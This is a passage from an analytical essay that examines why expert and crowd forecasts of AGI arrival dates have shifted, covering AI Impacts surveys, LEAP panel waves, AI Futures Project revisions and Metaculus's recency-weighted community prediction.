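Grace and colleagues also estimated the timeline indirectly. They asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it, then assumed progress would continue at the same rate. The median result was 19 more years. The 2023 survey therefore produced estimates of 19, 24 and 93 years for reaching roughly the same level of ability.

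All these gaps except the one between 19 and 24 years are larger than the 13-year shift in the HLMI date, but they don't explain the shift. Each wave used both versions of the HLMI question, so the effect of the wording should largely cancel in comparisons between waves. Even the longer of the two waits in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the overall wait of about 38 years in 2022.

The gaps suggest that many researchers had no settled date in mind and worked one out when they saw the question, so their answers could depend on what they happened to be thinking about. Some may have understood the same words differently in the two years. A researcher who read "unaided machines can accomplish every task" in the summer of 2022 might have thought of a robot, and one who read it in October 2023 might have thought of ChatGPT.

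### Who answered in 2022 and 2023

The expansion from two venues to six is the most obvious reason to suspect a composition effect. To check this, Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the other four venues. The two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months, and their FAOL dates differed by about six years, a small part of the 48-year FAOL shift. The difference was less than seven months for all but two of the tasks.

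ChatGPT attracted many people to AI, but these newcomers can hardly have affected the 2023 survey results. The team invited only people who had published at one of the six venues in 2022, and OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until November 30 of that year.

A change in respondents' geographical mix may also have contributed to the 13-year shift. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others, and they made up 39% of those who answered the question in 2023. Even if their share had been half as large in 2022, the increase would explain only about two of the 13 years.

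None of these checks covers people who chose not to answer. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who didn't. The share of people working in industry was 61% as large among respondents as among nonrespondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Correcting for these imbalances would probably change little, because citation counts had no significant relationship with predicted HLMI dates and the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both industry and academia.

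Some people may also have skipped the survey because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many were written from the perspective of people who fear an existential risk from AI. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey (492) answered nothing. If many of them shared Dietterich's objection, the estimates of risk are too high. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys may also attract too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve, which would make the estimated dates too early.

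Either bias could explain a change between waves only if it had become stronger or weaker, which could have happened after a year in which AI was constantly in the news. In 2023, people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of AI smarter than humans gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. If the news had made the first group much more likely to respond, the risk estimates should have gone up. They didn't, and only about 10% of respondents said they had given the subject "a great deal" of thought.

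*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, using a question adapted from the general one about extinction. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range. Small changes to the wording and more than two years of AI progress could explain part of the difference from the researchers' 5%, but people who choose to attend a talk on existential risk are also likely to be more worried about it than most AI researchers.

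### Adamczewski's reanalysis

The published dates also depend on how the analyst combines the answers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data for AI Impacts' series and tested each step of the original method.

The choice of curve fitted to each respondent's answers made little difference to the overall results. The original team's type of curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski used a more flexible curve that matches every point exactly, but the original curve's errors had mostly averaged out.

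The choice of average matters more. The original team took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year. Adamczewski used the median, which gives lower probabilities for early years and higher ones for later years. He isn't confident that this is an improvement. Unlike the mean, the median doesn't reflect how extreme the most extreme answers are.

His other major change was to combine the HLMI and FAOL questions into a single forecast. He argued that they cover nearly the same thing and that the media had reported the HLMI date far more often. The combined forecast is much later than the HLMI forecast alone.

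| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both combined, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of the original method gives 2110 for FAOL instead of the published 2116.)

The 2047 and 2073 estimates differ by 26 years, twice the shift between the 2022 and 2023 waves. Adamczewski reanalysed only the 2023 wave, so his results don't show how far the combined date moved. But the expected waits for HLMI and FAOL both shortened by about a third, so a combined date would almost certainly have moved earlier too.

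The reanalysis also helps explain why the FAOL date is so erratic. On the original curve, the probability takes 733 years to rise from 50% to 80%. When a curve is that flat, raising it by a few percentage points can make the 50% date decades earlier. Adamczewski found that opinion about FAOL by 2080 or 2100 was polarised, with one large group of respondents near 0% and another near 100%. If 48 of 100 people are certain that FAOL will arrive by 2100 and the rest are certain it won't, the average probability is 48% and the 50% date is after 2100. If three of the doubters change their minds, the average is 51% and the date is before 2100. The 48-year shift in FAOL may therefore reflect a fairly small minority changing their minds, and its close match with the proportional change in HLMI could be partly a coincidence.

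Respondents also disagreed widely on the combined forecast. For 2048, the middle half gave chances ranging from 1% to 60%. Adamczewski recommends that anyone quoting the survey give this range, or at least two points on the curve, instead of a single median year. Readers could then also see whether the whole forecast had moved between waves or only the part near 50%.

### After 2023

AI Impacts published its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". If a passing mood had caused the 2023 shift, expected dates should have returned to their pre-ChatGPT levels, and the subtitle suggests that they did not. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because AI stayed in the news throughout 2024 and new models gave researchers further reasons to expect HLMI early.

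In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. In the 2023 AI Impacts wave, 35% said that somewhat or much slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 39% preferred faster progress. The difference could mean that researchers have become more worried, but Sandle's figure is second-hand, and the two surveys may have questioned different kinds of researchers. The surveys also measured different things, support for a slowdown in one and the pace that would make researchers most optimistic in the other, and even small changes in wording had large effects in the AI Impacts surveys.

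## The same people asked again

AI Impacts draws a new sample for each of its surveys, so its results can't show how many researchers changed their minds. Asking the same people again would show this, including changes that cancel out in the average. If half of a group moves its predicted dates ten years earlier and the other half ten years later, the average barely changes even though everyone gave a different answer.

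Asking the same people again removes the composition effect if most of them reply, but it is still hard to tell whether evidence, mood or deference changed their answers. Repetition can also distort the answers. People may repeat an answer they remember in order to seem consistent. Those who had no settled view may give a different number without having changed their minds.

### Researchers in 2016 and 2019

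In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues describe what they believe was the first survey to question the same AI researchers again. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their 2016 answers to the same version of the HLMI question.

The group's median date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, so the median wait grew from 46 years to 57. If the yearly chance of HLMI is constant, its chance of arriving within a decade fell only from 14% to 11%. With so few people, the change was not statistically significant.

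AI was often in the news between the two surveys. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked Go player in 2017, and in 2019 OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse. If publicity alone made researchers expect HLMI sooner, these 49 people should have given earlier dates in the second survey. There is no sign that they did, although a modest shift could easily go undetected in such a small group.

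The fresh sample that Zhang's team surveyed in 2019 gave a median of 2060, compared with 2058 for everyone who had answered in 2016, but the fresh sample was forecasting an easier milestone. The 2019 question required machines to beat the median worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, while the 2016 question required them to beat human workers at every task. A similar date for an easier milestone suggests that expectations had, if anything, moved later.

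Yet researchers in 2019 expected several specific achievements much sooner. Their median date for an AI-written New York Times bestseller was 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that recent advances in language models may be the reason. Researchers apparently noticed this progress but didn't take it as a sign that machines would soon do everything. The opposite happened between 2022 and 2023, when the HLMI date moved much further than the dates for individual tasks.

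### Nine months on the expert panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, has matched answers from more people over a more eventful period. The institute asked panelists in the first wave to forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, and repeated the question in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists gave probabilities for levels of the Technological Richter Scale, a ten-level ranking of technologies devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10.

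The table shows the average expected level in each wave. The experts and superforecasters are the 264 who completed both.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These figures concern the size of AI's impact, not the date of AGI. The institute's summary of the eighth wave includes AGI dates but no earlier estimates to compare them with. Asking about a fixed year at least avoids the problem that median dates tend to move later as time passes.

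Some people changed their forecasts much more than the small average changes suggest. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. Among 264 people, that would be about 40 large increases and 29 large decreases. If large changes were equally likely in either direction, chance would produce a split at least this uneven almost a quarter of the time. A level is a big step, such as the one from electricity to agriculture, so some of these people may have come up with a new answer in each wave instead of revising their old one.

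The share of matched experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common choice among superforecasters changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

Superforecasters also moved closer to the experts, narrowing the gap between the two groups' averages from 0.36 levels to 0.17. The institute publishes each wave's results, so some superforecasters may have deferred to the experts. But the experts' average rose, and it should have fallen if the two groups were simply moving toward each other. Either both groups responded to the same developments in AI or opinion outside the panel influenced both.

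The public's estimates changed least. This is evidence against a general change of mood among everyone who saw the headlines, but it doesn't rule out one among specialists, who probably read far more about AI than most people do.

A major benchmark result came out while the eighth wave was still open. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task it can complete 80% of the time, based on how long the task would take a human expert. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

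This could have served as a small event study, but the institute's summary doesn't compare answers from before and after 8 May. Such a comparison would need care, because only the last four days of the survey came after the result, and people who answer close to a deadline may differ from those who answer early. For the question on AI's impact, a researcher could address this by using the first wave to check whether people who answered after 8 May had moved further from their own 2025 forecasts than people who answered before it. The survey also asked whether AI will make people better or worse at forming meaningful relationships, and the result should hardly have affected those answers. If they had shifted as well, mood would be a more likely explanation.

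### How the panel connects speed and risk

The ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, was mostly about harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines an AI catastrophe as AI killing over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Panelists estimated its probability under two scenarios for 2030, one in which slow progress has left AI as a capable assistant and one in which rapid progress has produced AI that matches or surpasses the best humans. The table shows the experts' median estimates.

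| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Experts put the chance at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050 when they assumed nothing about speed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

The institute's summary gives no earlier answers to these questions, so we can't tell from it whether the panel's risk estimates have changed. But we can use the median expert's figures to work out how much a change in timelines should affect estimates of risk. Suppose slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities. A forecaster who shared those figures and gave rapid progress a 25% chance would put the risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. If new evidence raised the chance of rapid progress to 50%, the risk would rise only to 3%. A large change in someone's timeline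 can therefore produce a change in risk small enough to be lost in rounding.

In their written explanations, optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures first.

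The panelists' written reasons show that people can draw opposite conclusions from similar news. One question asked when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. Panelists who expected this soon cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. Those who expected it later argued that governments have less need to act when companies hold back voluntarily. A researcher can check whether panelists who changed their forecasts cite anything that happened since the previous wave, but this can't prove that the evidence caused the change, because people can find reasons for a number they chose by feeling.

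The wording of another LEAP question drew criticism in November 2025. The first wave described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match when 2030 came. The institute at first presented the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability experts gave that scenario. A critic pointed out that these are different quantities. Someone who thinks 30% of the panel will choose a scenario should answer 30%, whether they are 51% or 99% sure of that. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

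The critic also objected that even the slow scenario required a lot of progress, including AI that could handle about half of freelance software jobs of up to a day's work. One of the report's authors replied that panelists had only to pick the best match, so the slow option also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. If panelists disagree that much about what AI can already do, they may also read the same scenario differently from one wave to the next. Because the question asks what colleagues will say, a higher answer next time could mean that panelists expect faster progress, or only that they expect their colleagues to think progress was fast.

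### Forecasters who publish their revisions

Some people repeatedly publish the date by which they expect AGI and explain what changed. In 2023 and 2024, most of the well-known forecasters who did this moved their dates earlier. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, his colleague Eli Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all moved theirs later. In one comparison of repeat forecasters, the only person to move earlier that year was Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI. Todd (2026) has since concluded, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, that most forecasts, including his own, were too slow. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the comparison who revised their date moved it earlier.

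The comparison is rough. Its compiler had to treat different definitions of AGI as equivalent, and some forecasters had changed their own definitions. It also covers only people who chose to publish, and people whose views haven't changed have less reason to write about them.

The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project, the small research group that Kokotajlo leads. At the end of 2025 it published a new forecasting model with later dates. The Irish Examiner, in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027. This overstated the revision, because 2027 was the date in the team's scenario, not every member's median. When *AI 2027* came out, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030. Kokotajlo said that progress had been somewhat slower than in the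 scenario, and that the team's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when they published it.

The team then compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, new data had raised the figure to about 75%. The result depends on which measures are included. In an exchange on Second Thoughts, a critic noted that "uplift", or how much AI speeds up software developers, was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The reply was that AI companies' revenue had by then overtaken the prediction.

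In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In about three months, his expected wait had fallen from almost four years to a little over two. In the comments on the update, another forecaster gave figures, then corrected them toward slightly longer timelines because they had thought more carefully, not because of any news. They admitted that their views weren't very stable.

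In August the team reported that its dates had moved only slightly earlier, and added a forecasting method that can be checked by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made software engineers twice as fast, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He assumed that the speed-up minus 1 would double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which points to the spring of 2028.

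The wait depends heavily on the inputs. Anthropic's employees had estimated in April that AI made them about four times as fast, and the team's adjusted reading of their surveys gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. With those numbers the wait is only about nine months. Kokotajlo thought the employees were probably overestimating, and he said he had chosen a slower doubling time partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher he respected.

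### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic's internal models were improving. METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and interviewing staff. They combined the models' scores on many tests into one index, and estimated that it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reported a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficult the tests were.

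METR also guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. That would mean AI was progressing about 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this figure to revise their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, and called METR's report their biggest single source of evidence.

They now forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will arrive, which is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. At the end of September, after that month's public warnings about extinction, he told a US Senate subcommittee that he still gave about the same odds for AI taking over the research process (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony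 Sept 2026*). In November the update's authors all thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI development.

The team reached its dates in several ways.

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent rate of improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
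| Extending the share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, using only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Several of these six pieces of evidence use Anthropic's data or its employees' impressions, so a mistake in either could move more than one date in the same direction.

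Another weakness of the February date is that it depends on simulations that had seemed very unlikely three months earlier. The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, and the team kept those in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. With Kokotajlo's settings, the model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large. The method also treats 1.7 as known, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration as low as 1.3. In that case, AI's 80% share would make progress only 1.24 times as fast.

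That low probability helps answer the charge that the team should have seen its revision coming. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a roundup of reactions to METR's report, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that many people were only correcting an earlier failure to update, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already said their research was speeding up. This is Carlsmith's point about foreseeable fear, and it probably applies to some of them. But the AI Futures Project had a forecast on record, and the result was far outside it. A large revision was reasonable if METR's estimate was right. The team could not settle why its model had been wrong, which is a reason to be careful about the new dates too.

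Mowshowitz also worried that some people were overreacting. He put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so he and the AI Futures Project disagreed much less about the date than about whether METR's report was surprising.

Sentinel, a forecasting group, also moved its date for superhuman AI, from 2031 to about 2028, Nextgov/FCW reported that month. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, attributed experts' shift to earlier dates to AI speeding up research, which could create a runaway loop. Sentinel's forecasters may have reacted to METR's data, to the AI Futures Project's revision or to evidence of their own, and the two dates alone can't show which.

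In the same week, the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris responded to the AI Futures Project's update by giving a "maybe 20%" chance that AI misalignment would make normal life impossible within a year (Wennerberg, 2026, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*). LEAP's median expert, even when assuming rapid progress, had given a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2030. Shlegeris's definition is broader, since it includes wars and other collateral damage, but the difference is still striking. We can't count his figure as a revision without an earlier answer from him to the same question.

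### Shared stories and published models

Sceptics think these forecasters are mostly following a story. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". Other critics argue that a vivid chain of events can seem probable because it is coherent, and that a model won't correct this if its makers choose both its structure and its inputs. On this view, if forecasters read one another and share a picture of how AI will develop, their estimates will tend to move together, whatever their models contain.

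The repeat forecasters moved their timelines in the same direction, to later dates in 2025 and to earlier dates in 2026. These shifts could reflect a shared story or shared evidence, because the forecasters also saw the same AI releases. There is more direct evidence of imitation from the person who compiled the comparison, who had also moved to an earlier date. This person took other people's revisions as a sign of where the next ones would go, and so as a reason to update immediately. If many forecasters reason like this, one revision can set off several more without any new information about AI.

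The AI Futures Project acknowledged in August that its members might have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views when they chose the model's inputs. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen the simplified model's results when he set his inputs for uplift. Each forecaster also uses judgement to adjust the model's output. Brendan Halstead, for example, thought its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

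Still, a group that was only defending its story would have had little reason to lengthen its timelines in 2025, when *AI 2027* was at its most famous and critics were likely to treat any delay as a defeat. Because the group published its models, outsiders can also see which input produced a change. In November it was a specific measurement, which later data can confirm or overturn. The earlier revisions left more room for judgement, since plausible differences in two inputs were enough to shorten a 21-month wait to nine months.

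When he shared the update, Kokotajlo said he felt fear, sadness and anger, 凤凰网 reported. This doesn't settle whether mood affected his forecast, because someone who had just concluded that dangerous AI was a year away could be expected to feel that way. A better reason for caution is that the team published the update quickly, because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

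Scheduled updates avoid part of this problem. The team had planned to publish new forecasts every quarter, so quiet periods would be recorded as well as dramatic ones, and in August its forecast dates hardly changed. But the question had changed slightly, because the team decided that its forecasts would from then on assume AI development as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some members already assumed this, but anyone who hadn't could now give an earlier date without changing their mind about AI.

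## Metaculus forecasts around model releases

Metaculus collects forecasts continuously, so an observer can compare its AGI date just before and just after a model release, which the yearly surveys and the LEAP panel rarely allow. Its AGI forecasts go back to early 2020, before OpenAI released GPT-3. The date has often moved by years around AI news. But the group of forecasters keeps changing, and Metaculus gives the newest forecasts much more weight than the rest.

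### The two AGI questions

People often quote "the Metaculus date for AGI", but Metaculus has two such questions, and their dates have been almost 15 years apart. Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, posed the weaker one in January 2020 as *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* It requires a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest
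- work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to
- do well on the maths section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages
- learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 of its rooms

The stricter question opened that August. It requires a single system to pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from instructions, and score highly on tests of knowledge. Both questions also require the system to be able to explain itself, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

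Neither definition is quite what most people mean by AGI. In a comment on Leong's forum post *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022), Ryan Carey warned that the weaker question's four tasks were "already almost solved" and that solving them wouldn't automate all human work. The question was still open in mid-2026. Its date probably depends partly on when someone gives one system tests that AI companies have little reason to run.

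### How few forecasts can move the date

Metaculus describes the community prediction as a consensus of recent forecasts. It keeps each user's latest forecast until the user replaces or withdraws it, and ranks the forecasts from oldest to newest. The forecast at rank n gets a weight proportional to e^√n. For a date question, Metaculus uses these weights to average the users' probability curves and publishes the median of the averaged curve.

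On a question with n forecasters, about √n new forecasts are enough to change the prediction substantially. With 354 forecasters, the newest 19 have 42% of the weight and the newest 24 have about half. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so have half the weight, although they are only 3% of the crowd. Weighting recent forecasts more heavily helps the prediction respond to news, but it also means that a burst of new forecasters after a famous model release can outweigh hundreds of people who forecast a few months earlier.

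Users who enter the same forecast again, which Metaculus calls reaffirming, should also move to the front of the queue, so the date can change even if nobody has joined or changed their mind.

Metaculus combines its users' forecasts, so a user who thinks the combined forecast is wrong can only add one more, while a trader in a prediction market can profit by correcting the price. The site scores forecasters for accuracy, but on an AGI question the final score may be years away. Some visitors don't take the questions very seriously. In October 2025, the weaker question's page listed factors that could change the date. An AI enrolling at an art school in Vienna had 22 votes, and more reliable AI agents had one.

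*Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found that the community was less accurate on questions where its prediction had moved more, with a correlation of 0.26. Hard questions can produce both more movement and more error, so the correlation doesn't show that the movement was excessive.

### The dates since 2020

Most values in the table below were noted or saved at the time. The earliest come from The Decoder and comments on Leong's post. *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022), on the blog New Savanna, recorded the forecast date on seven days that year. Neither the blog nor Leong's post names the question it tracks, but their dates fit the weaker one much better.

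Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, recorded the forecast dates for both weak AGI and the stricter definition of AGI ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin gives the forecast for the stricter definition as it stood at the start of 2025 and in January 2026. The March 2026 value comes from Longterm Wiki, and the other recent values come from copies of Metaculus pages.

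| When | Recent AI news | Weaker question | Stricter question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | None (before GPT-3) | 2050 | Not yet open |
| August 2020 | GPT-3 | 2032 | Just opened |
| October 2021 | No GPT-4 yet | 2047 | |
| Early 2022 | None (before the April papers) | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| 12 April 2022 | PaLM, Chinchilla, DALL-E 2 | 2036 | |
| 21 April 2022 | The same papers | January 2032 | |
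| 3 July 2022 | Flamingo, Gato | March 2029 | |
| 9 December 2022 | ChatGPT | October 2027 | |
| 24 March 2023 | GPT-4 | About 2025 | About 2033 |
| By July 2023 | GPT-4 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Start of 2025 | Reasoning models o1 and o3 | | July 2031 |
| Late October 2025 | GPT-5 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 29 January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | November 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | September 2032 |
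| About spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| After mid-May 2026 | Claude Mythos | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| After 10 November 2026 | The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* | | April 2030 |

The Decoder dates the early 2022 values only to about a year before its article. They probably come from before April 2022, since the weaker date had already reached 2036 by April 12.

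After GPT-3, the weaker date was 18 years earlier than at the start of 2020. Only about 20 people had been forecasting, so a handful of new forecasts could have caused much of the change. By October 2021 the date had moved 15 years later. One commenter wondered whether people were disappointed that OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. The writer gwern, replying to Leong, found the 2021 drift puzzling because many results that year supported the idea that larger models would keep improving. The crowd had either overreacted in 2020 or responded too slowly in 2021.

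ChatGPT had little effect at first. The weaker date moved 17 months earlier between July and 9 December 2022, but only the last nine days came after the release. New Savanna concluded that if ChatGPT had moved the date at all, it was "not by much". This fits the view that ChatGPT mostly drew attention to abilities that forecasters already knew about. By late March 2023, ten days after GPT-4's release, the date had moved about another two years earlier.

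The forecast date for the stricter question moved about 25 years earlier between early 2022 and July 2023, although most of the famous new systems worked with language or images and the question also requires robotics. One reader of Leong's 2023 post extended the trend and got an AGI arrival date of October 2025 using all the data, or October 31, 2023 using only the data from 2022 onward. Another reader replied that the data also fitted a single steep drop in early 2022, followed by little change.

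The second reader was closer to the truth. From March 2023 to November 2026, every stricter date in the table is between 2030 and 2033. But the wait until the forecast date shrank from about ten years to under three and a half. If each forecast is taken to imply the same chance of AGI every year, that yearly chance rose from about 7% to about 18%.

In 2025 the stricter date moved 28 months later. A constant yearly chance of AGI would account for about 13 of those months, leaving about 15 to explain. Wiblin gives several technical reasons. Training models to reason about maths and code hadn't made them much better at tasks such as booking a flight, and most of their improvement had come from letting them think for longer, which is expensive to repeat.

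Ryan Greenblatt also explained his revision in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), on the blog of the safety group Redwood Research. He moved his dates later because he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, but judged that the actual pace was only somewhat above the historical rate.

Mood may have contributed too. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin notes that GPT-5 was in line with the existing trend but the public saw it as a flop. He thinks moods about AI have swung since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". Opinion reversed soon after he explained the pessimism of 2025, largely because programmers found that Claude Opus 4.5, released in November, could complete long projects alone. Metaculus forecasts were slow to change. In late January 2026, the forecast date on its stricter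 question was five months later than in October, and it moved clearly earlier than 2032 only after mid-May.

### Six years in a few days in April 2022

On 12 April 2022, Leong reported that the Metaculus date had dropped by six years, to 2036, and suggested that recent papers had caused the change. In the previous two weeks, Google had published its language model PaLM, DeepMind had shown with Chinchilla how to train such models more efficiently, and OpenAI had announced the image generator DALL-E 2.

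Commenters pointed out that the date had been even earlier, 2032, in both August and November 2020. AI had improved a great deal since then, so it was odd that the crowd now expected AGI later.

One commenter also noticed that about 60 people had joined the question in the previous few days, increasing the number of forecasters by about 20%. They suspected that the papers had set off a panic on LessWrong, which the blog Slate Star Codex had then amplified. The commenter couldn't tell whether the new forecasts were thoughtful responses to the papers or came from people following the crowd. Basil Halperin, an economist, asked whether existing forecasters had changed their predictions or newcomers had predicted earlier dates. He found that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month.

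The weighting formula shows how much this matters. If none of the existing forecasters had touched their forecasts, the 60 newcomers would have made up 17% of the crowd but had 83% of the weight. A combined median of about 2035 among the newcomers would then have been enough to move the published date from 2042 to 2036, without anyone changing their mind. (This assumes that both groups expected a constant yearly chance of AGI.)

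But if everyone else had revised their forecasts at about the same time, the newcomers would have had only about 17% of the weight. In that case, they could not quite have moved the date that far even if they had all been certain that AGI would arrive by 2036, so the existing forecasters must have shifted their forecasts too. The published date is the same in both cases, and only the individual forecasts could show which is closer to what happened.

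Some of the movement clearly had little to do with new evidence. On 19 April, New Savanna recorded a forecast of November 2032 at about 2 pm and 14 June 2032 at 4:42 pm. It is hard to imagine what anyone could have learned about AI in under three hours to justify a five-month change, but a few new forecasts could easily have caused it.

Other facts suggest that the crowd was responding to something real. The date didn't bounce back, as it should have if a passing mood had moved it. On 3 July, 82 days after Leong's post, it was March 2029, seven years earlier than the date he reported. DeepMind had published another two striking systems by then, Flamingo and Gato, so the later fall could be a response to them. Newcomers who left their early dates in place could also have kept the average down for a while.

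Forecasts on another question started moving before the April papers. Since 2016, Metaculus has asked whether machines will match human intelligence before 2040. According to Andrews and Farboodi, the forecast probability rose steeply from January to June 2022. A rush of visitors in April therefore can't explain the start of that rise. On the stricter AGI question, gwern saw the turning point as early as December 2021, although another reader thought the data were too noisy to identify the month.

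Carey's warning suggests another possibility, that news moved the date by getting people to look at the question properly. Someone who visited the page because of the excitement and then read the four requirements carefully might have chosen an early date even without the new papers.

### What a proper event study would need

Nobody appears to have published a full event study of the Metaculus AGI dates. Andrews and Farboodi come closest. They sort 30 model releases by how the stricter date moved, but don't test whether those movements were unusual. The date moved earlier around 17 releases and later around 13. If each direction were equally likely, chance would produce a split at least that uneven more than half the time. Releases therefore don't seem to have reliably moved the date earlier, although some may have had large effects.

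Metaculus has the individual forecasts that a better study would need. It would involve several steps:

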